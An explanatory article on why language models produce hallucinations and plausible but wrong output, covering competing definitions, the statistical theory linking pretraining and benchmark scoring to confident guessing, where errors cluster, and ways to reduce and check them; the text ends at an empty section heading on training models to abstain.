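# Hallucination and plausible but wrong output from language models: how to recognise it, check for it and budget for the checking

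## Kinds of wrong output, from gibberish to the missing requirement

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a computer program that produces text, including program code, in reply to written instructions. People use these models to answer questions, summarise documents and write software, and some of the output is wrong. Some wrong output is gibberish, so visibly broken that nobody would use it. Other output contains a plausible error, meaning that it reads as correct but is wrong. The best-known kind is the hallucination, a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, such as a reference to a court case that never took place. Output can also be wrong without containing anything false, because it lacks something that was required. Some kinds of error take much more effort than others to notice for the reviewer, the person who must accept,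 repair or reject the output.

### How a model produces text

A model works in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It calculates which tokens are likely to come next in a text. The program picks one of the most likely, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks less likely tokens, so the same request can produce different answers.

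The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers have the model predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which for ChatGPT included billions of internet pages. In post-training, they fine-tune the model to follow instructions, and human trainers judge its outputs so that later ones come closer to what people want. The user then supplies a prompt, which consists of the request and any accompanying documents. An agent is a model that works in steps with tools, for example to read files, edit code and run tests. The result of each step is added to the text from which the model predicts the next step.

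Next-token prediction doesn't check whether the text is true. Scientific American's opinion article *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* makes this point central to its argument. An agent can add a check by running a test or looking something up, but this verifies only what the test or lookup covers.

### What it takes to notice the fault

Suppose a shop asks a model for a web page where signed-in customers can search their past orders. One possible output is half a function followed by the same line repeated until the output stops. Another looks like a finished program but calls a search library that does not exist. A third runs and finds orders by keyword, but shows customers each other's orders. A fourth shows customers only their own orders and responds at once when the shop has 100 orders on file, but stalls when it has a million.

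A reviewer can recognise broken text at a glance. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) observes that earlier, simpler language models often produced plain nonsense, which made their mistakes easy to spot, and that the fluency of modern models has removed this warning sign. Output that contradicts itself is a little harder to catch because the reviewer has to read all of it carefully, though they need no other source to check it.

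A reviewer needs an outside source to identify a false statement. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an answer that says Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature for his novels of alienation and surrealism. Murakami does write such novels, but Jon Fosse won the prize. The false part of the answer reads as well as the true part, so the reviewer has to check the prize records to find the error. The missing search library is the same kind of error. Its name looks like the name of a real library, and the reviewer has to check a package index or try to run the program to learn that it doesn't exist.

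To catch output that contradicts a supplied document, a reader has to check it against that document, and an encyclopaedia won't help. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, a news article reports that a company's quarterly revenue was $2.1 billion, below analysts' expectations of $2.3 billion. The summary gives the correct revenue but says the company exceeded expectations. A reader who sees only the summary has no reason to doubt it.

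None of these checks catches the faults in the remaining two order pages. No reference work lists what this shop's page must do, and the request didn't mention privacy or growth. Both are unstated requirements, which are properties the output must have even though the request leaves them out. To notice that they are missing, a reviewer has to know that the page is for customers who are strangers to one another, and for a shop that hopes to have more than 100 orders. Someone who signs in with a test account, searches for "lamp" and gets the right lamp will see nothing wrong with either page.

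Most published classifications define each kind of error by the relation between the output and some reference, and leave out the reader, as Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) point out in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*. A hedged mistake that a reader notices and discounts gets the same label as a confident one that the reader acts on. Müller and colleagues had 193 people without professional AI experience question language models and rate the answers on a scale from −1 to +1. The participants gave factual accuracy 0.34, the ease of verifying sources 0.18, and the absence of deceptive presentation 0.09. The session was designed to provoke hallucinations and nobody checked whether the answers were right, so these ratings are impressions. They do suggest that ordinary readers are less troubled by errors than by being unable to spot them.

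Automatic reviewers have the same problem. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained to detect eleven types of hallucination and tested on 2,248 outputs, half of them faulty. The main model put 83% of the outputs in the right category, but its F1 score was only 35.9 out of 100 on wrongly recalled facts and 26.9 on facts that the text had muddled or misinterpreted. F1 combines how many of the flagged cases are real with how many of the real cases get flagged. The model often passed such errors as correct, and Xu and colleagues conclude that this was chiefly because it lacked the background knowledge. Another model had planted most of the test errors on instruction, so the scores are weak evidence about natural mistakes, but it is notable that the detector did worst where the answer lay outside the text.

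### What counts as a hallucination

"Hallucination" was originally a positive term in generative modelling. According to *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data*, it came from image enhancement, where it described programs that added convincing detail to a blurred photograph of a face, which face recognition needed. Liu and colleagues write that its use as a criticism of text started in machine translation, where it described translations unrelated to the source sentence.

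On this older view, a hallucination is output unfaithful to a source. Research on summarising made the definition stricter by counting any passage that the input document does not support, even if it is true. It also introduced a now-standard distinction between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which add something the source neither supports nor contradicts. Alansari and Luqman illustrate the extrinsic kind with an answer that correctly says who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. The date may well be right, but the reference text does not contain it.

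As models began to answer questions without a source document, the meaning of "hallucination" shifted towards output that is false about the world. The two senses can conflict. Liu and colleagues imagine a prompt that states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and then asks where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries would call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the source, but one who works on factual questions would call it correct.

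Liu and colleagues propose that anyone who counts hallucinations should first specify a reference world (a document, a database, the state of a web page), which part of it the model had access to, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. Each claim in the output is then true, false or unknown relative to that reference world. Let *C(y)* be the set of claims that an output *y* makes, and let *T(x, c)* be the truth value that the reference world gives claim *c* for input *x*. The output contains a hallucination if and only if *T(x, c)* = false for at least one *c* in *C(y)*. A reported 40% cut in hallucinations therefore means very little to someone comparing products unless they know what reference was used. This definition is narrower than the summarisers' because an unsupported addition is classed as unknown and so does not count as a hallucination.

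A third camp defines hallucination by how the output presents the error. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) want to reserve the word for confident incorrectness. They argue that fluency is not a useful criterion, because nearly everything a current model produces is fluent, and that what matters is whether the text gives the reader a cue to check it. "I don't know" and "I am not sure, but maybe" both give that cue, while a flat assertion does not. When they audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences, only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. All but one agreed that hallucination and expressed uncertainty should be kept apart, but only four reported having done so in their own work. The sample is small, but the difference between what respondents endorsed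 and what they did is hard to put down to chance, and it means that many published hallucination rates mix confident errors with expressions of uncertainty.

Some definitions of hallucination are so wide that they cover almost any failure. The much-quoted definition "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content" includes gibberish. Xu and colleagues include repetitive or disjointed text, and also output that misses a specified format, length or tone. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), another survey, counts every response that falls outside the set of acceptable ones. *The impact of AI hallucination on the chatbot service quality in e-commerce* even includes grammatical output that "deviates from user expectations". Definitions this wide may suit a study of customer satisfaction, but they are of little use to a reviewer, who can no longer tell from the word "hallucination" what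 to check.

For checking, it is most useful to define a hallucination as a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, a definition that draws on all three camps. It includes unsupported statements because a reviewer has to search for the source of an invented detail even if the detail turns out to be true. It leaves out hedged statements because readers can already see that those need checking. Whether an invention counts as a hallucination also depends on the purpose of the text. Alansari and Luqman's invented Sarah Collins, the first person on Mars, is a hallucination in an answer to a factual question but an ordinary character in a short story.

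### The quarrel over the word

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a sensory experience without an external stimulus. In *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) object to using this term for language models because the models have no sensory experiences and so cannot mistake one for reality. They prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for producing incorrect details of a story without recognising them as incorrect. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* describes human confabulations as false memories that fill a gap, fit the context of the person's life and carry no intention to deceive. This description fits an invented citation fairly well. Smith and colleagues concede that fewer people understand "confabulation", but count it as an advantage that the word does not imply consciousness. That argument is weaker, because patients who confabulate are conscious and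 typically believe what they are saying.

Researchers have given "confabulation" two opposing technical meanings. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* applies it to claims that are wrong and arbitrary. For example, when given identical instructions to name the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the right variant of a protein and sometimes the wrong one. Kim and colleagues apply the term to errors that persist however the question is phrased. They classify the inconsistent answer about sotorasib as a "semantic illusion" and explicitly not as a confabulation.

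Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which about 40% of researchers preferred the term "fabrication". It doesn't suggest perception or memory, though in everyday use it hints at deceit. It also suits an invented library better than a wrong date. Xu and colleagues use it only for content with no basis in established knowledge, not for content that established knowledge contradicts.

The most provocative candidate is "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used to mean speech from someone who does not care whether it is true. The Scientific American article contrasts the model with Macbeth, who sees a dagger that is not there because his eyes, which normally keep him in touch with the world, fail him. A language model, the article argues, aims only to produce humanlike text, so it is working normally even when the text is false. The article adds that "hallucination" misleads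 the public about how the technology works, encourages people to think the machine has a mind, and may shift blame away from the programmers and users. *Large language models and their big bullshit potential* (Fisher, 2024) partly agrees. It argues that models can bullshit when they answer factual questions without first assessing the content for truth, but that they need not if they have suitable guardrails, so the charge has to be made against particular systems.

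The term "bullshit" doesn't help a reviewer separate false sentences from true ones, whoever is right about the philosophy. It describes how the text was produced, and by the Scientific American article's account it applies to true and false sentences alike. A reviewer needs a word for the sentences that must be removed. "Hallucination" is a poor metaphor, but it is established, and Liu and colleagues are probably right that attempts to ban it are unrealistic.

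### Why insecure code that works is a different error

Liu and colleagues write that "we do not call every wrong answer a hallucination", and they illustrate the distinction with an agent told to click "Submit" on a payment form whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". If the agent tries to click a Submit button, it has hallucinated, because its action presupposes something false about the page. If it registers the two buttons correctly but chooses badly between them, it has made a planning error. If it registers them correctly but disregards the goal, it has failed to follow instructions.

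The same test separates the order pages. A program that calls a nonexistent library is a hallucination in the strict sense, because it falsely presupposes that the library exists. The code for the page that shows customers each other's orders makes no false claim. Its libraries exist, its database query is valid, and the orders it displays are real, but it lacks a line restricting the results to the customer who is signed in. That omission is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make a program do what its owner forbids, and it makes the page a plausible error but not a hallucination. The page that stalls at a million orders is also a plausible error but not a hallucination, since everything it displays is correct. If the model adds a comment to the leaking page saying that customers can see only their own orders, the comment is a hallucination, and the reviewer has two faults to deal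 with.

The distinction determines which checks can work. A reviewer who looks up every library and function will catch the invented one but miss the leak. So will a functional test (an automatic check that a program does what was asked on given inputs) if its only input is one customer searching for one lamp.

It also affects the repair. If the model could have restricted the results but nobody told it to and it did not infer the need, the leak is a specification failure, and a fuller request may fix it. If the request included the restriction and the model could not meet it, the leak is a capability failure, and the reviewer will have to fix the code by hand or find a better model. The code may be identical in both cases, so the reviewer has to read the request as well to tell which failure it is.

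## Where to expect errors, and why training produces confident guesses

Few reviewers have time to check every sentence and every line of code with equal care, so they need to know where errors are likely. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed theory of why training leads to hallucinations. Three of its four authors work at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

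Kalai's team asked DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. When they asked three popular models for the title of his doctoral dissertation, each gave a different wrong title. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes such errors likely even if the training text contains no falsehoods, and that the tests developers use to judge their models then reward guessing.

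### From writing text to judging it

A program can avoid false statements entirely by always outputting "I don't know", or by only copying sentences from an error-free training set. But neither program would match the probabilities of the training text as a whole, which is the aim of pretraining. The proof therefore has to show that a model that matches them well will also produce errors.

It does so by comparing two tasks. One is to generate text. The other is to answer yes or no to the question "Is this a valid output?" Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible pieces of text into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and leave gibberish aside. They then imagine an exam in which half the items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in training, and half are errors picked at random from E. Any language model can sit this exam, because it assigns a probability to every text.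 If the probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, the answer counts as "valid", and otherwise as "error". The result is a lower bound on how often the model generates errors:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a text generated by the base model (the model after pretraining and before post-training) is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of exam items that the same model misjudges. The letters stand for "Is-It-Valid".
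- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. For questions, it is the largest number of valid answers that any question has, divided by the smallest number of wrong ones.
- δ is a calibration error. It takes all the texts that the model rates above the threshold and compares their total probability under the model with their total probability in the training text.

The factor of 2 comes from splitting the misjudged items into errors that the model accepts as valid and valid texts that it rates too low. Each error has a weight of 1/(2|E|) in the exam, but the model accepts it only if it would generate it with a probability above 1/|E|, so each accepted error adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. For the second group, if texts below the threshold make up 20% of the training text, a calibrated model also gives such texts a total probability of 20%. The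 valid ones have a combined probability of at most |V|/|E|, since there are at most |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. The rest of the 20% must fall on errors.

### Birthdays, and facts that appear once

Birthdays are a simple example of the bound. If we ignore leap years, a question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". Suppose the training text always answers with a date, and the model has learned the birthdays for 80% of the questions, while those for the other 20% were not in its training text.

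In the exam the model makes no mistakes about the people it has learned. About the others it does no better than a coin. If it accepts every date, it is right about all the true ones and wrong about all the false ones. If it rejects every date, the reverse happens. If it accepts 100 of the 365 dates, it has a 100/365 chance of accepting the true one, and on average it also accepts 100/365 of the false ones. Half its judgements are wrong in each case. So err_iiv is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the bound becomes

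err ≥ 2 × 0.1 − 2/364 − δ ≈ 0.195 − δ

With δ at zero, the model gets at least 19.5% of birthdays wrong. A model that spreads its guesses evenly over the year for unfamiliar people gets 19.9% wrong, which is close to this minimum.

You can estimate the share of birthdays missing from a training set from those that appear in it exactly once. The method goes back to Alan Turing. If many items in a sample appear only once, the next item is quite likely to be new. Einstein's birthday appears in many texts, but a less famous person's may appear only in an obituary. If 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved an earlier form of this result, which did not include questions or the option of answering "I don't know".

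The "about" matters for small training sets. With N training examples, of which a share sr are the only ones to answer their question, the full statement for birthdays is

err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

and it holds with a probability of at least 99%. For sr = 20% and a billion examples, the floor is 18.9% if δ is zero. For a million examples it is only 7.7%. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is no more than slightly above sr, so for large training sets the floor is close to the best that a calibrated model can do.

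The guaranteed errors fall on facts the model never saw in training. The number of facts it saw only once is used to estimate how many it never saw. The model may have memorised every one of the once-seen facts.

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship on n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it. As they raised the share of facts seen only once in training from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose in a nearly straight line from about 0% to about 50%. The rise was less steep than the simple rule suggests because calibration got worse at the same time, and the bound subtracts calibration error. This is good evidence for the trend, though n-gram models are far simpler than the language models people use.

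The floor applies only to arbitrary facts, which a model cannot work out from anything else. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the publication year of *The Shining*, which a model must have read somewhere, with the inequality 2.345754 < 8.754, which follows from a rule even if nobody has written it down. Much of what people ask falls between the two. Functions in a software library often follow a naming pattern, so a model can sometimes correctly guess the name of a function it has never seen, and its wrong guesses look convincing because they follow the same pattern.

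### What the bound leaves open

A model is usually called calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. δ measures a weaker property. Kalai and colleagues compare it to taking only the days when a weather forecaster put the chance of rain above some threshold, and checking whether the average forecast for those days matched how often it rained. A model that gives every text the same probability has a δ of zero, even though it has learned nothing.

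They expect δ to be small after pretraining because δ is the slope of the quantity that pretraining minimises. If δ is not zero, the model's predictions could be improved by multiplying the probabilities of all the texts above the threshold by some factor close to 1 and rescaling the rest to fit, so training has not yet reached its goal. This argument assumes that the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment and that training has run its course. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 fit the prediction. On multiple-choice questions, the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards outputs judged to be good. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the paper, Vempala (2025) added that post-training reduced both hallucinations and calibration.

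A model can avoid errors only by being miscalibrated in this sense. Suppose the birthday model makes no errors because it replies "I don't know" about the 20% of people it has never seen. Since the training text always gives a date, δ is now 0.2, and the right-hand side of the bound falls just below zero. But miscalibration does not guarantee fewer errors. If the model instead replies "1 January" about all of those people, δ is also almost 0.2 and the bound again rules out no error rate, but the model is wrong about nearly all of them.

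The bound doesn't give an error rate for any product, because the models people use have gone through post-training and many can search the web. Outsiders also usually can't count the facts that appear only once in the training data. Even for a base model, the bound is an average over many questions and doesn't identify which answers are wrong. It also treats a biography with one wrong date the same as one that is entirely invented.

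Kalai and colleagues note that their bound does not cover errors that depend on context found in neither the question nor the answer. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning land lines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. This omission matters especially for code. The order page that shows customers each other's orders is an error of this kind, so the bound does not apply to how often models leave out an unstated requirement.

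### Why the tests reward a guess

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, by answering "I don't know" or otherwise declining to guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, discourage this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess at a stranger's birthday has an expected score of 1/365, while abstaining scores zero. Of two models with the same knowledge, the one that always guesses will therefore score higher than the one that abstains when unsure.

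"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten influential benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for abstention. The tenth, WildBench, has other language models rate answers to real user requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to an answer that does not help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair answer with factual errors or hallucinations, so a model may still score higher by making something up than by abstaining. For programmers, the most relevant example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 problems from real software projects. A model that submits a faulty repair gets the same score as one that reports it could not find the cause.

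The remedy they propose is to charge for wrong answers and to announce the price. Each question would carry an instruction to answer only if the model is more than *t* confident, where a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points. If *p* is the probability that the answer is right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At t = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this case, which does not match its own formula.) A model that is 60% sure then expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points and should abstain, while one that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 and should answer.

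| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score if 60% sure | Expected score if 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (usual scoring) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Some school examinations have long deducted points for wrong answers, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want each question to state a confidence threshold, because then, whatever the threshold, the best policy is to answer when confidence exceeds it and otherwise abstain. They also want this rule added to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, since those benchmarks could easily outweigh a separate hallucination test.

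The arithmetic is sound, but the claim that benchmarks make hallucinations persist is less secure than the bound. The 2025 paper supports it with an argument and a survey of scoring rules, and reports no experiment in which a change of scoring made a model hallucinate less. The claim also assumes that developers tune their models to leaderboards. They surely do to some extent, but they can also train models directly to abstain, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that post-training reduces some errors, such as the repetition of conspiracy theories. The incentive probably explains part of the guessing that remains, but nobody has shown how much.

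### Whether hallucination is inevitable

People have drawn opposite conclusions from the same paper. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* reported it as an admission that models will always hallucinate. IIT Library's *Hallucinations are inherent to AI*, a university library guide, cites it and tells students that hallucinations are inevitable. OpenAI's own summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, lists "Hallucinations are inevitable" as a misconception, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. The paper supports OpenAI. It limits the claim of inevitability to base models, and gives the example of a program that avoids hallucinating by answering only what it can from a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replying "I don't know" to everything else.

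Other researchers have tried to prove that every model must hallucinate. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, define a hallucination as any disagreement between a model and a "ground truth" function that gives the correct output for each input. They show that no computable model can learn every computable function, so a model used as a general problem solver must sometimes be wrong. Proofs in this area often use a diagonal argument, which lists all the possible models and then constructs a function that differs from the first model on the first input, from the second on the second, and so on, so that no model on the list matches it everywhere. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a related proof by Banerjee and colleagues, who reduce detecting hallucinations to the halting problem, the question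 of whether a given program will ever stop, which no general procedure can answer.

These theorems are compatible with OpenAI's reply because the two define hallucination differently. If a hallucination is any output that differs from the correct one, "I don't know" would seem to count whenever a correct answer exists, but it doesn't count if a hallucination is a falsehood presented as fact. The theorems also guarantee that some failure exists without showing that failures are common. Suzuki and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, and argue that this kind of inevitability cannot explain the problems people meet in practice. They are right as far as a reviewer is concerned, because a proof that every model fails on some input gives no reason to doubt one paragraph more than another.

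*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) attributes hallucination to the transformer, the design behind most current models. It argues that a transformer is built to produce coherent text, "has no option to suspend, defer, or abstain", and lacks the grasp of time and practical life that keeps people from certain mistakes. For example, a model asked to explain how Galileo's lessons influenced Aristotle may write a fluent account, even though Aristotle lived many centuries before Galileo. The same model often gives the correct dates for both men if asked directly.

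The Aristotle example describes a real kind of error, although Ackermann and Emanuilov concede that current leading models are less likely to make this particular one. Their claim about abstention is much weaker, because although a transformer must produce another token, the tokens can spell out "I don't know" or "Aristotle lived before Galileo". Kalai and colleagues' bound holds for any system that fits the probabilities of its training text, whether or not it is a transformer or works word by word.

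So a system that never hallucinates is possible, but it would have drawbacks. OpenAI accepts that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer. And a model that abstains whenever it lacks a source can't propose anything new. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models to suggest chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, then checked the suggestions against results published after the models' training data ended. Models consistently made more correct discoveries when their training sets contained more facts that appeared only once. Under their theory, if half of the plausible but unconfirmed candidates are true, a model would produce on average one falsehood for every discovery. That ratio may be acceptable in a laboratory that tests each candidate, but it would be too high for a legal brief.

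### How a model reacts to a name

To decline to answer at the right moment, a model needs some internal signal that it lacks the facts. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024, *Do I Know This Entity?*) found such a signal using sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal state, a long list of numbers, into simpler patterns. Some of these patterns indicate whether the model can recall facts about a named person or thing, such as an athlete or a film.

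Ferrando and colleagues then tested whether these patterns affect behaviour. When they strengthened the pattern for an unknown name, the model refused to answer questions about people it recognised. Strengthening the pattern for a known name made it invent details about people it didn't recognise, when it would otherwise have refused. The "unknown" pattern appears to disrupt the parts of the model that normally carry facts about a name to the point where it produces the answer. The patterns were found in a base model but also controlled refusals in the chat version, which suggests that post-training used a mechanism formed during pretraining.

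This experiment shows that a false signal of recognition is enough to cause a hallucination, but not how often that happens without interference. It is likely to happen with a name that appears often in the training data but with only a few facts, so that the name is familiar and the requested detail is missing. If so, asking for a moderately well-known person's date of birth may be riskier than asking for a complete stranger's, because the model is more likely to refuse to answer about the stranger.

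Models also differ in how they respond to unfamiliar names. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) describes asking a panel of models about people and other named entities, many of them obscure. One group of models frequently answered "unknown", while another never did and always produced a confident-looking biography, sometimes of the wrong person. A reviewer who has learned to rely on one model to answer "unknown" for obscure names should not assume that another model will do the same.

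### Errors when the facts are available

A model can also answer wrongly when it has the relevant facts but a stronger association points to a different answer. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They wrote biographical paragraphs that fitted two similar scientists, added one fact that ruled out one of them, and asked which scientist the text described. Across 2,925 questions and eight model configurations without web access, between 2.5% and 37.2% of answers were wrong when the options were names alone. In many of these cases, the model answered correctly when asked about the deciding fact on its own.

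A second test used 500 everyday choices in which the obvious option breaks a practical constraint. For example, a question might ask whether to walk or drive to a car wash around the corner, when the car has to be there. The tested DeepSeek model got 36.4% wrong, Claude 16.2%, GPT 8.8% and Gemini 3.6%. Because these are trick questions, the figures are a poor guide to ordinary error rates.

Hu and colleagues explain the errors by frequency. A path from cue to answer that was common in training outweighs the path the prompt calls for. Their proof assumes that the prompt does not change the relative weight of the two candidates, which comes close to assuming the conclusion, and the best configuration's 2.5% shows that models can answer from the deciding fact. Knowing the pattern of errors still helps a reviewer, who could otherwise look up every fact in such an answer, find each one correct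 and miss that the answer is about the wrong person.

Some tasks are poorly suited to a model's design. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. Kalai and colleagues point out that the model receives the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K rather than single letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and got it right. Searching the web would not have helped. Other problems, such as decrypting a message without the key, are too hard for any practical amount of computation.

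Training text also contains mistakes, which a model may repeat. Models can go wrong, too, when a question resembles a familiar one but differs in a detail. For example, some models answer incorrectly when asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. Kalai and colleagues attribute this error to questions that differ too much from the training text.

### Where a reviewer should expect errors

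- Specific details that follow from no rule and that few texts mention: birthdays, dissertation titles, page numbers, the exact name of a function in a little-used library.
- Obscure details about fairly well-known people, places and products, where the familiar name makes the answer look safe.
- Two people, cases or software packages that resemble each other. A set of correct facts may belong to the wrong one.
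- Requests in which one condition rules out the usual answer, particularly if the condition comes late or the rest reads like a standard question.
- Questions with a false premise, such as the one about Galileo and Aristotle.
- Counting, spelling and exact calculation when the model has shown no working and used no tool.
- Popular misconceptions, which the model may have read more often than their corrections.
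- Any answer to a request that left no room for "I don't know", such as a form in which every field must have a value.
- Anything that depends on circumstances missing from the request, including who will use a program and how much data it will have to handle.

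## Asking for sources and for "I don't know"

A user can reduce false statements before reviewing the output. The simplest step is to give the model the relevant document. The user can also let the model search, ask for a source for each claim, and set the confidence required for an answer other than "I don't know". Developers can go further and train a model to abstain.

### Supplying the document

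A model without access to someone's tenancy agreement has no way to work out the notice period, so it can only give a typical one. If the user pastes the agreement into the prompt, the model can copy the notice period from the text.

Developers automate this step with retrieval-augmented generation. A program splits a collection of documents into passages, picks those that best match the question and adds them to the prompt. If it picks the wrong passages, or the collection doesn't cover the question, the model may give a typical answer instead. An instruction such as "Answer only from the attached agreement, and write 'not in the document' if the answer isn't there" gives the model an alternative to guessing. The model can still misread a document that contains the answer, as happened with the summary in the first section that reported a revenue shortfall as a success.

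Hetzscholdt (2026) warns in *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* that file uploads can also fail without notice and that the assistant may write its analysis anyway. He cites an OpenAI test in which the o3 model answered questions about deleted images 86.7% of the time. o3 is an old model, so the figure is a poor guide to current assistants. Users can easily check for the failure before relying on the analysis by asking the assistant for the last sentence on page 3 and comparing the answer with the file.

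### Letting the model search

A model with a search tool writes a query, and the program adds the text of the pages it finds to the prompt. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports how search affected hallucination rates on HalluHard, which researchers in Switzerland and Germany built from 950 questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. A second model asked two follow-up questions after each one, to imitate a real conversation. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without search and about 30% with it. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, the rates were 53.8% and 38.2%. Newer models have since replaced both.

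The researchers checked separately whether each cited source existed and whether it supported the claim. For Opus 4.5 on the research questions, search cut the rate of nonexistent sources from 38.6% to 7% and the rate of sources that didn't support the claim from 83.9% to 29.5%. So with search on, a real source that didn't support the claim was about four times as common as a nonexistent one. In one example, the model cited the right paper about a benchmark but made up some of the details.

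A reviewer can expose many errors in answers written without search just by finding that a cited source does not exist. When the model has used search, most of the links work, so somebody has to read the pages behind them.

Longer reasoning before the answer also reduced hallucinations, but not consistently. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary chat model. Models that reasoned more tended to write longer answers with more claims, which gave them more chances to be wrong. A user who needs one fact is therefore better off asking for just that fact than for an essay that contains it.

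### Asking for a source for each claim

Asking for one source per claim shows a reviewer where to look and makes unsupported claims visible, because their sources are missing. The request can be worded like this: "For each claim, first copy the sentence that supports it, with the page number, and then state the claim. Leave out any claim if you can't find a sentence that supports it."

The order of the quotation and the claim matters because a model predicts each token from the text before it. A claim written after the quotation can follow from it, but a model that writes the claim first may then pick or invent a quotation to fit. This argument is based on how generation works and is worth testing on the documents in question.

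Asking for sources is much less useful when the model has neither a document nor a search tool. It then has to produce citations from what it learned in training, and it is likely to get arbitrary details such as exact titles and page numbers wrong, so its citations are at best leads to follow up. The 38.6% figure for missing sources in HalluHard comes from this situation.

Even a real source, quoted accurately, can fail to support the claim. A model might correctly quote a study of mice to support a statement about patients. Putting the quotation next to the claim makes this error easier to find, but a person still has to compare them.

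### Saying how sure the model must be

The user can also set a threshold, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 90% confident and otherwise to write "I don't know". Another option is to let the model answer and then use a second prompt to ask for its confidence between 0 and 1, as *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) suggests. In the paper's example, a model answers that the Bank of Canada intends to raise interest rates and gives a confidence of 0.65, which is low enough to send the answer for checking.

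According to Pesaranghader and Li, models can often predict better than chance whether their answers are correct. That makes the number useful for deciding what to check first. To use it as a threshold, one also needs to know whether it is calibrated. A common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into bins by stated confidence:

ECE = Σ (|B_m|/n) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

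Here n is the number of answers, |B_m| is the number in bin m, acc(B_m) is the share of answers in that bin that are right, and conf(B_m) is their average stated confidence. Suppose a developer has 1,000 answers that people have checked, and 400 fall in the top bin with an average confidence of 0.92. If only 75% of those 400 are right, the bin adds 0.4 × 0.17 = 0.068 to the error. A user who trusted the stated confidence would expect 32 wrong answers among the 400 and get 100.

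A low ECE doesn't guarantee that a model's stated confidence is useful. A model that is right 60% of the time and always gives its confidence as 0.6 has an ECE of zero, but its confidence can't be used to separate right answers from wrong ones. Models also give some false answers with high confidence every time, so no confidence threshold will stop them.

### Training a model to abstain

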